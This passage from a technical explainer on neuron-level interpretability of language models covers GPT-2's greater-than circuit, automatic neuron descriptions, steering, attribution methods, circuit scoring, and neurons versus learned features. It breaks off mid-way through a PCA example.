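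The final normalisation doesn't change this, because it divides the whole vector for a prompt by one number and so only rescales the rows. Layer 11 could change it if MLP 11 uses the neuron's output, since MLP 11 can respond differently for different start years. The argument therefore covers only the direct route to the logits, which accounts for most of MLP 10's effect.

The maps of the top neurons vary a good deal. The third most important neuron contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50, but for other start years it favors some end years over others in a clear pattern. The tenth lowers the logits of all end years equally when the start year is among the last ten or so. This leaves the order of the end years unchanged but moves probability to tokens that aren't years, which may be useful when hardly any valid years remain.

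### A four-year example

Suppose that the only years are 31, 32, 33 and 34, and that a layer should add 1 to the logit of every year after the start year and 0 to the rest:

| Start year | "31" | "32" | "33" | "34" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now take one neuron whose activations for the four start years are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and whose preferences for the four end years are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its map is:

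| Start year | "31" | "32" | "33" | "34" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 32 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 33 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron boosts late years, and more strongly when the start year is early. But the values in each row rise evenly from left to right, with no jump at the start year.

The target table has rank three. Its first three rows each have their first 1 in a different column, so none of them is a combination of the other two, and the last row is all zeros. Each neuron adds a table of rank one, and a sum of n such tables has rank at most n, so reproducing the target exactly takes at least three neurons. Adding a constant to a whole row would leave the relative probabilities of the years unchanged, but it wouldn't reduce the number of neurons needed.

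Three neurons are also enough, and they can share the work in more than one way:

- **By start year.** One neuron is active only when the start year is 31 and raises 32, 33 and 34. Another is active only for 32 and raises 33 and 34. The last is active only for 33 and raises 34.
- **By end year.** One neuron is active when the start year is below 32 and raises only 32. Another is active below 33 and raises only 33. The last is active below 34 and raises only 34.

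The neurons in the first scheme store a list of answers for each start year, while those in the second check whether the start year is below a threshold. The neurons' contributions add up to the same table in both schemes, so we can tell the schemes apart only by mapping the individual neurons. The top neurons of MLP 10 fit neither scheme neatly, since several of them cover wide ranges of both start and end years.

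### Why a constant preference scores well

The task doesn't require the exact table, because a model can succeed just by giving valid years more probability than invalid ones. One neuron that ignores the start year can do that, like the model that always answers "99". Suppose its activation is always 1 and it adds 0, 2, 4 and 6 to the logits of the four years. If those were the only tokens, the model would give them probabilities of 0.2%, 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.5%. Later years rank above earlier ones, so every valid year ranks above every invalid one. This fixed output would give a probability difference of 99.6% for a start year of 31, 96.4% for 32 and 73.0% for 33.

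Cutoff sharpness exposes such a neuron. Four years are too few to show how, but the real task has 97 start years. If the output never changes, nearly all the terms cancel when one averages over them:

$$\frac{1}{97}\sum_{YY=02}^{98}\left(p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}\right) = \frac{p_{98} + p_{99} - p_{01} - p_{02}}{97} \le \frac{1}{97} \approx 1.0\%.$$

GPT-2 small averages 6.0%, which no fixed preference could reach. A neuron like this may still be part of the mechanism, providing a general slope towards later years while other neurons supply the cutoff.

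### Adding up the neurons of MLP 10

On the real task, the exact greater-than table has 97 independent rows, so reproducing it would take at least 97 neurons. Approximating it takes far fewer. The best rank-one table captures 81% of the exact table, measured by the sum of squared entries, and the best rank-ten table captures 98%. The best rank-one table corresponds to a neuron that is most active for early start years and favours late end years, much like the one in the four-year example. The errors in these approximations are mostly along the cutoff, because reproducing a sharp edge that moves from row to row takes many independent patterns.

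The maps of MLP 10 look roughly as we would expect from this arithmetic, although real neurons need not come close to the best possible ones. The top ten neurons add up to only a rough version of greater-than, but the pattern became sharper when Hanna and colleagues added up the top 100 or 200. For each start year, the summed scores rose consistently between that year and the next. Hanna and colleagues report that neurons in the other MLPs combine similarly.

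Adding maps together assumes that the neurons don't affect one another's contributions. This assumption could fail even on the direct paths, because removing several neurons at once changes the length of the residual stream and therefore the normalisation. To check, Hanna and colleagues patched the direct paths of all ten neurons at once, using values from the 01 prompt, and measured the change in the logits. The change was identical to the sum of the ten separate effects.

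The agreement holds for logits, but probabilities need not add up this way, as the example of the three redundant neurons showed. A clear picture also doesn't show how much of the model's performance the ten neurons account for. To measure that, one would give the other 3,062 neurons their 01 values, leave the ten unchanged, and see how much of the probability difference remains.

### Naming a neuron from the text that activates it

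The map describes a neuron only on the year prompts. To find out what else activates it, researchers usually collect the passages of ordinary text that activate it most and look for something they have in common. Since large models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, language models now do much of this work. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a procedure in which GPT-4 writes an explanation for a neuron and then helps score it. OpenAI published explanations for every neuron in GPT-2 and called them imperfect.

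Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, made the procedure cheap enough to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a large collection of web pages and chats, and save the passages on which the neuron is most active. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative activations too, so each neuron gets a separate description for each sign.
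2. Give 10 to 20 of these passages to a language model, the explainer, with the most strongly activating tokens marked. Have it write 25 candidate descriptions.
3. Give each description to another language model, the simulator, along with new passages. Using the description, it predicts the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, and keep the description with the highest score.

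Generating many candidate descriptions helps a lot, because their scores can differ widely for a single neuron. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about "word fragments" such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while one about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01.

Choi and colleagues compared the results with descriptions that a human expert had written for 100 random neurons. The automatic descriptions had an average correlation score of 0.61, and the human ones 0.55. Part of the gap may come from the simulator, which they had trained on descriptions from a similar explainer. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34. The expert also tried only about three descriptions per neuron. The automatic descriptions seem about as good as an expert's, but neither kind seems very precise, since a correlation of 0.61 corresponds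 to only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

The test passages also limit what the score means. For each neuron, 20 of the 25 passages come from its highest activations in the test data and five are random. Choi and colleagues found that a neuron can contribute strongly to an answer when its activation is well below its highest values, and the description may not apply at those lower levels. They also found neurons described as biblical that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. An MLP 10 neuron with a moderate activation on the year prompts could get a misleading description in the same way.

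Even a clear pattern among the top passages can be misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined unit 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In one collection of sentences, the unit seemed to respond to song titles. In sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples were about historical events or began with a date. A collection of books suggested a third interpretation. The units that the 2021 paper examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, according to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey that covers this work.

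A neuron's top examples depend on the dataset. If a dataset contains many song titles, they may be the top examples only because they lie further in the direction the neuron measures than the other sentences in that dataset, and someone could wrongly conclude that the neuron detects song titles. Checking several datasets and some moderate activations makes this mistake less likely. These checks don't cover what the neuron writes, so even a correct description of its inputs may not predict how it affects the answer.

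### Testing a name by steering

Steering tests a description by multiplying the neuron's activation by a number $\alpha$ and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts. Setting $\alpha = 0$ silences the neuron, as in zero ablation, $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing, and $\alpha = 2$ doubles the neuron's contribution.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked it 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. In the circuit for this example, they found a group of neurons that seemed to make the model name a capital. The neuron in this group with the highest estimated contribution was L23/N8079 (neuron 8079 of layer 23). They studied its negative activations. Its automatic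 description was the word "is" in phrases about state capitals.

That description covers when the neuron is active. Arora and colleagues proposed that its effect is to make the model "say a capital". If so, changing its activation should affect whether the model names a capital at all. They multiplied the activation by values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. In most of the 50 examples, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

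When the neuron was changed, the model often answered with the state instead of its capital. This suggests that the model had already worked out the state and that the neuron helps it go on to the capital. If the change had damaged the model in general, we would expect more varied errors. The result also fits the rank-one argument. Through its direct route, a neuron can raise the scores of capitals as a class, but other parts of the model have to choose Austin for one question and Sacramento for another.

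The experiment supports the name "say a capital" but does not rule out similar ones. A neuron that makes the model give a city rather than a state could produce the same switch. Doubling the neuron on questions about a state's largest city could help separate these possibilities. If the name is right, some answers should shift towards the capital. Steering random neurons of similar strength would show how unusual the effect is.

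According to the map, scaling an MLP 10 neuron in the greater-than task should strengthen or weaken its fixed preferences along the direct route by the same factor in every row. It shouldn't move a jump in those preferences to another year.

### Describing neurons by their role in a graph

A description based on top examples and the logit lens covers only what happens near the neuron, so it misses earlier text that activated the neuron and effects that pass through later layers. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position than the prediction.

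ADAG is an automatic system that describes neurons by their role in an attribution graph. The nodes of such a graph are input tokens, important neurons and possible output tokens, and its connections estimate how much one node contributes to another. For every neuron on every prompt, ADAG computes two lists of numbers:

$$\text{input attribution}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output contribution}_t = a_j\,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_t}{\partial a_j}.$$

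Here $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$. The input attribution estimates how much each token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output contribution estimates how much the neuron added to the logit of each candidate answer. The derivatives come from a simplified version of the model that holds its nonlinear operations fixed at their values for that prompt.

If a neuron affects the logits only directly, its output contributions are one row of its logit-lens map, apart from the adjustment for normalisation. ADAG also includes the neuron's effects through later layers. Those layers can respond differently on each prompt, so the full set of output contributions need not have rank one.

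ADAG then groups neurons with similar lists and has language models describe each group's inputs and outputs separately. As in Choi and colleagues' procedure, a simulator predicts the numbers from each description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real numbers. Arora and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with a human expert's on eight groups of neurons that researchers had assembled by hand for the Dallas question. The automatic descriptions scored about the same as the human ones for inputs (0.774 and 0.779) and higher for outputs (0.812 and 0.648).

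The advantage on outputs may be smaller than it looks. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the output descriptions and simulated their effects, and it may simulate more accurately from its own phrasing. ADAG also picked the best of 20 candidates for each group, and scored them on the same prompts the explainer had worked from. The sample was small, with eight groups from one question.

Interventions on the groups provide separate evidence. Without intervention, the model answered "Austin" to the Dallas question with a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues silenced a group labelled "Dallas Texas", that probability fell to 52.7%, and the probability of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. When they silenced "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Silencing the same group in the Los Angeles question made "California" the top answer. Silencing most other groups individually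 had little effect.

The results were less consistent for a prompt that sometimes leads the model to give dangerous medical advice. Arora and colleagues silenced or doubled groups of neurons, generated 50 answers each time, and had a language model judge whether the advice was harmful. Without intervention, 28% of answers were harmful.

| ADAG's label for the group | Harmful answers, group silenced | Harmful answers, group doubled |
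|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label fits its result, since silencing a group that redirects the model towards safety should produce more harmful answers. Two other labels, read naturally, would lead a reader to expect the opposite of what happened. Silencing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and silencing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. The labels are short, somewhat ambiguous summaries written by a language model, and nobody could have relied on them to predict the effects of steering.

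A label can also be accurate and still explain very little. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model describe and group features in graphs of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The features came from transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate an MLP using units that are rarely active. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 group names described an arithmetic mechanism such as carrying. Most referred to particular digits or symbols, and 29% described the group only as producing numbers. Yet on a sample of 20 graphs, a language model given only a group's description identified a member of that group among ten candidates 87% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

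Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works. Similarly, the label "two-digit years" might predict the activation of a neuron in MLP 10 well but leave out which years the neuron favours and how it combines with other neurons to put the cutoff in the right place.

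## Finding groups of neurons at scale

The neurons of MLP 10 produce the greater-than pattern only when their contributions are added together, so explaining a behaviour usually requires finding a group of neurons. Hanna and colleagues could patch each neuron in one layer separately, but doing this for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 prompts would take about 138 million runs of a model some 65 times larger than GPT-2 small. Testing each neuron at every token position would take several times as many runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients, then intervene only on the neurons that look important.

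### Estimating effects from gradients

The gradient of a metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric changes when the activation moves a little. One ordinary run of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a network's weights, give this rate for every neuron at once. If the rate stayed constant however far the activation moved, then replacing $a_j(x)$ with $v$ would change the metric $m$ by

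$$(v - a_j(x))\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}.$$

For zero ablation, $v = 0$, and the estimated loss is activation times gradient,

$$a_j(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}.$$

A neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.2 gets a score of 0.6. If $v$ is instead the counterfactual value $a_j(x')$, the score estimates the effect of patching. This method is called attribution patching.

The rate at which the metric changes with a neuron's activation is often not constant. Suppose the metric rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching in the counterfactual activation would lower the metric by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated change is zero.

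Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over the whole way from the counterfactual value to the original one. With $\delta_j = a_j(x) - a_j(x')$,

$$\text{IG}_j = \delta_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{a_j = a_j(x') + \alpha \delta_j} d\alpha \;\approx\; \delta_j\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{a_j = a_j(x') + \frac{i}{n}\delta_j}.$$

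In the example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. With ten steps, three fall on the rising part, so the score is 0.9. If only one neuron moves at a time, the integral equals the true effect of patching it, but the method saves no time. Moving many neurons together saves time but makes the scores approximate again. The method was designed for a network's inputs, and Arora and colleagues list several versions for internal activations that differ in what moves along the path.

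Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. It changes how that pass treats the nonlinear operations, by holding part of each one fixed at its value on the current prompt:

| Operation | Formula | What RelP holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (RMSNorm) | $x_i / \sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$ | the divisor |
| Activation function (SiLU) | $z \cdot \sigma(z)$ | the factor $\sigma(z)$, which lies between 0 and 1 |
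| Attention | $\sum_s \alpha_{q,s}\, v_s$ | the attention weights $\alpha_{q,s}$ |

The score is then

$$\text{RelP}_j = \delta_j\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{fixed}}}{\partial a_j},$$

where $m_{\text{fixed}}$ is the metric in this simplified model. Without a counterfactual, $a_j(x)$ takes the place of $\delta_j$. The model's output on the prompt stays the same, because only the backward pass changes.

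SiLU shows why this can help. The function has its minimum, about −0.28, at $z = -1.28$. Its gradient there is zero, so with plain gradients anything that acts through $z$ would get a score of zero. With $\sigma(z)$ fixed at 0.22, the slope is 0.22 and the score is −0.28, which equals the output.

Llama's MLPs need one more correction because each neuron's activation is a product of two factors that both depend on the residual stream. If the factors are 3 and 2, the activation is 6, but input times gradient gives 6 for each factor and 12 in total. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product so the scores add up to the output. Arora and colleagues call this the half rule.

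Because RelP holds the attention weights fixed, it misses any effect a neuron has by changing where a later head attends. It is also unclear how much RelP improves on simple attribution patching. On the *MIB* benchmark, Arora and colleagues compared methods for picking out heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1. They scored each method by how far the performance of its circuits was from the full model's, in either direction. RelP and attribution patching both averaged 0.08 (lower is better), while two versions of integrated gradients averaged 0.10 and 0.16. For single neurons, they compared RelP only with integrated gradients.

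### Scoring a group

A ranking of neurons is only a list of candidates. To test the top $k$ as a circuit, Arora and colleagues set all the other neurons to their average activations and measured how much of the behaviour survived. Let $m(M)$ be the full model's average score, $m(\varnothing)$ the score with every neuron ablated, $m(C)$ the score with only the circuit $C$ left intact, and $m(M \setminus C)$ the score with only the circuit ablated. Then

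$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name. If the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model scores 1, the circuit alone scores 4.8, and the model without the circuit scores 1.2, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. These scores are not directly comparable with Hanna and colleagues' figure of 89%, because that figure is a ratio with no baseline subtracted and comes from patching with the 01 prompt.

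Both scores apply within a chosen scope. A test of MLP neurons, for example, leaves the attention heads in place, so the circuit can use their outputs even though the heads don't count as part of it.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama

Arora and colleagues used these scores to question the common belief that neurons are a poor unit for circuits because behaviours spread over too many of them. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. The model should give a higher logit to "have" than to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and the reverse after "The secretary near the cars". For each of the benchmark's four sentence types, they ranked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. The metric was the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

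Earlier comparisons had often treated the coordinates of an MLP's output vector as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations $a_j$, from which the layer computes that vector, and found circuits about 100 times smaller that performed equally well. They attribute this to the nonlinear function, which acts on each activation separately and so makes a network more likely to represent something useful in a single activation. No such function acts separately on the output coordinates, so a useful direction can span many of them.

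With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's neurons, and the fraction is even smaller if the same neuron is counted separately at each token position, as it is in the circuits.

They compared these circuits with ones made from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separately trained network that rewrites a vector from the model as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits, but using RelP removed this difference. Gemma 2 2B and 9B gave similar results with integrated gradients. Neurons also did well when the ranking used single sentences instead of matched pairs.

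The neurons in one of the circuits look relevant to grammar. At the subject and the preposition after it, the neurons are mostly in middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One neuron in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages. Just before the verb, the most important neurons are in the last few layers and relate to verb forms. The connections between neurons are harder to interpret than the neurons themselves. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed around 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

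### How the agreement circuit changes in training

A circuit found in a finished model may look quite different earlier in training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracks agreement through the training of Pythia 1B and ten versions of the smaller Pythia 410M with different random seeds. Pythia 1B reached 99.0% accuracy by step 2,000 of 143,000 and ended at 94.8%.

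At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues used RelP to rank the neurons at the subject's position, then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing them with the activations from the opposite sentence (with "key" instead of "keys") had to move the preference at least halfway to its value for that sentence.

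The groups tended to shrink after the models had learned agreement, and levelled off about halfway through training. The decline was uneven. Pythia 1B's group had about 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. But the group kept a stable core, since all 21 neurons from step 18,000 were also in the group at step 8,000, 20 were in the group at step 50,000, and 18 were in the group at the end of training. In two of the ten smaller models, the groups grew sharply again when training briefly went wrong and the loss jumped.

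The heads changed as well. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 of Pythia 1B carried almost all the information about number to the end of the sentence. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and many of the same neurons gradually began to act through it instead.

For the fully trained Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues built a circuit by hand from this head and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons respond to plurals at the subject, and eight affect the choice of verb at the end of the sentence, though some of these favor the wrong verb. Averaging out the circuit removed 78% of the preference for the right verb. Averaging out the head and all the neurons in the layers under study, about 6,000 times as many neurons, removed 83%. The circuit accounted for 67% to 86% of the preference on other sentence types and 73% on real sentences from Wikipedia. It is incomplete, since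 another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about grammatical number.

Yao and colleagues only hypothesise about why the circuit shrinks. The model may first combine whatever features help, and later build something more specialised on top of them. Whatever the cause, the size of a neuron circuit depends on the training stage as well as the task, and a compact circuit in one finished model does not guarantee one in another.

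### The Dallas circuit

Agreement needs only one piece of information, singular or plural. Arora and colleagues used the Dallas question to test whether neurons would also show an intermediate step, here Texas. They used the sum of the five highest logits as the metric, scored every neuron of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with RelP, and kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of the total. After they excluded 12 neurons by hand, 257 remained.

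From these they picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six clusters:

| Cluster | Neurons | Example of what the descriptions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | the word "capital" in several languages |
| State | 6 | the word "state", and statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Houston and other places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | the state itself |
| Say a capital | 4 | phrases about capitals |
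| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

They steered each cluster with a single factor between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six clusters changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the clusters' names. For instance, suppressing the Texas cluster made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the sixth, the "state" cluster, left the top answer unchanged. Perhaps the model doesn't need the word "state" to get from Dallas to Texas, or perhaps other neurons among the 257 carry the same information.

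The six clusters match those that other researchers had found for this question in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons. The match is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because Arora and colleagues knew those categories when they chose the neurons, and they left 234 of the 257 out of the clusters. The steering results are better evidence, because a neuron's description alone cannot make the model change its answer.

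### Groups that recur across prompts

In both of these studies, a person chose the behaviour first. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, worked in the other direction. They looked for neurons that are often important at the same time, and only afterwards asked what they do. The procedure, run on Llama 3.1 8B, has four steps:

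1. Take about 10 million passages of web text, Wikipedia and mathematics. At the last token of each, score every neuron by the size of its activation times the gradient of the log probability of the top answer. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
2. Build a graph in which two neurons are connected if they appear together in the top five lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Without this correction, neurons that are important almost everywhere would be connected to everything.
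3. Split the graph into communities, groups with many strong connections inside them, using a standard algorithm. Repeat this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. Test the groups on another 10 million passages.

The tests compare the model's probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $q$ after an intervention, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

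The divergence is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of one token, the divergence is about 0.7 when the intervention halves that token's probability and about 0.2 when the probability falls to 82%. Shilov and colleagues used these two values as thresholds. A group is necessary on a prompt if setting its neurons to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7. It is sufficient if the divergence is at most 0.2 when the group is kept and the other MLP neurons in the same layers are removed, except for a few "always on" neurons that are important on a large share of prompts. Sufficiency also requires a divergence of at least 0.7 when the group is removed along with the others, because otherwise any group would seem sufficient in layers that hardly affect the answer.

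One of the groups has six neurons, each in a different layer between 2 and 14, and makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top answer is "essential", and without the six neurons it is "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 passages ending in "an":

| Neurons removed, out of 86,016 in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
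|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 |
| All except the four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons made almost no difference. Removing the six in the group did more damage than removing nearly everything, perhaps because the remaining neurons then pushed the model towards words like "crucial". The group is also highly redundant. In a follow-up on 100 prompts, with all other neurons in the six layers ablated, removing any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. A search that removed one neuron at a time could therefore easily have missed them all. Other groups are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

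On 10.3% of the new passages, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. This fell to 8.7% when a single group had to pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to pass in at least twelve. Some of this coverage is due to chance, because each passage is tested with many groups and sets of layers. In a smaller run, the real groups covered 9.94% of passages and groups with shuffled members covered 2.91%. Groups based on the gradient alone covered 6.31% in that run, and those based on the activation alone covered 2.72%, which supports using the scoring formula instead.

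The method found no small group on most passages. Where it did find one, the group explains only what certain layers contribute, not the whole prediction. Simple behaviours were the most common: a language model classified 42.3% of the groups as completing common phrases such as "each other", and only 3.7% as retrieving facts or computing something. The true share of behaviour that depends on small groups could be higher, because the search covers only the last token and so would miss the neurons at the subject that Yao and colleagues found. Each split also puts a neuron in only one group, even if several behaviours use it.

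### Neurons or learned features

Researchers disagree about whether to describe a circuit in terms of neurons at all. The main alternatives are SAE features and transcoders. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones.

Arora and colleagues give two practical arguments for neurons. First, neurons are part of the model, whereas an SAE only approximates the vector it re-expresses, leaving an error term that no feature accounts for. In their agreement test, the SAE circuits could include this error term as a node, even though no one can interpret it. Second, neurons need no extra training. Using SAEs in a study like that of Yao and colleagues, which covers many checkpoints of eleven models, would require training new SAEs for each checkpoint. Learned features also have flaws. For example, training can split one concept across several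 features. Arora and colleagues recommend getting as much as possible out of neurons first.

One reason to use learned features is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network with more useful features than neurons has to store them in overlapping combinations. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, raise this as a problem for explanations of single neurons in computer vision.

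In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) produced the effect on purpose by training a small language model on children's stories and allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. This made the neurons much easier to describe. Given only a description of a neuron, a language model could tell texts that activate it from texts that don't 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. By their measure, 80% of what a typical neuron in the new layer responded to came from about 150 of the original neurons. One neuron in the new layer responded to body parts, verbs after "they", words that follow "together", and expressions of time.

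This shows that compression can mix features, at least in a small model. It doesn't show how much mixing occurs in Llama or GPT-2, whose neurons weren't made by compressing a known set. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Nick Cammarata, who proposes that much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that generalise across related patterns.

Learned features did not fully recover the known neurons either. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the sparse layer and compared each neuron's output vector with the closest learned one. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both dictionaries had the right size, which no one would know for a real model. A transcoder has to predict the layer's output from its input, while an SAE only has to reproduce the output. This seems to bring the transcoder's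 features closer to what the layer computes.

The dispute is partly due to researchers measuring different things. Finding a small circuit shows that a few units are enough for one behaviour on one set of prompts. Those units could still respond to unrelated things in other text, and Arora and colleagues' agreement results would hold either way. This may not matter to someone who wants to control or locate a behaviour, but it matters to someone who wants a description of a neuron that holds across all text.

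### Greater-than in a transcoder

The greater-than task allows a direct comparison between transcoder features and neurons. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies a cross-layer transcoder to GPT-2 small, with 49,152 features in each layer, 16 times the number of neurons. The researchers built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and collected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely answers. They then drew the same kind of map for these features that Hanna and colleagues had drawn for neurons.

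The transcoder found relevant features without any patching, but they are messier than the neurons. One of the most influential features raises late end years, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and raises end years from about 10 to 30, and a third is active only for 11. Some features have no obvious connection to the task, such as one that raises even end years when the start year is odd and another that raises multiples of five. One feature does the opposite of greater-than, raising early end years when the start year is below 27.

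Each of Goodfire's maps has rank one, like the neurons' maps, so no feature can move the cutoff by itself either. The narrow features resemble the scheme in which each unit stores the answers for a few start years. That would suggest something closer to memorisation than the broad neurons of MLP 10 do.

However, the method may have produced that impression. Every feature in the graph had to be active for 1711, so the graph could include a feature that works only near 11 but not one that works only near 60. Transcoder training also rewards rarely active features, which favours narrow ones. Goodfire's researchers chose the examples by hand and suggest that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. To test whether GPT-2 relies on such special cases, one could select features over all start years, then ablate the narrow ones and check whether the cutoff disappears only for the years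 those features cover.

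## Applying PCA to component outputs

Neurons and transcoder features divide an MLP's output into units that stay the same for every task. An attention head has no neurons, so finding out what a head like a7.h10 contributes requires another way to break up its output. PCA does this by finding the directions along which the output varies most over a chosen set of prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an early example from 1991, when Elman used PCA to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

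### From outputs to a plot

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose $n$ prompts that differ in one quantity, such as the start year, and in as little else as possible.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the output $c_i$ of one component at one token position.
3. Subtract the average output $\bar{c}$ from every vector, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $X$.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition (SVD) of $X$.
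5. Plot each prompt's first two coordinates and colour the points by the quantity.

The SVD writes the matrix as

$$X = U \Sigma V^{\top},$$

where the columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $V$ are the principal directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. The first direction is the one along which the centred outputs spread out most,

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i \big((c_i - \bar{c}) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

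and each later direction does the same among the directions at right angles to all earlier ones. The coordinate of prompt $i$ on direction $k$, and the share of the total variance along that direction, are

$$z_{ik} = (c_i - \bar{c}) \cdot v_k, \qquad \text{share}_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

PCA doesn't use the start years, so any order in the plot reflects order in the vectors. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, so a plot can come out mirrored. If two singular values are nearly equal, their axes can also rotate freely within the plane they span, and only the plane is meaningful.

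Suppose a component writes vectors of just three numbers, and we record its output for four start years:

| Start year | Output | After centring | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (2, 0, 10) | (−2, −4, 0) | −4.2 | 1.4 |
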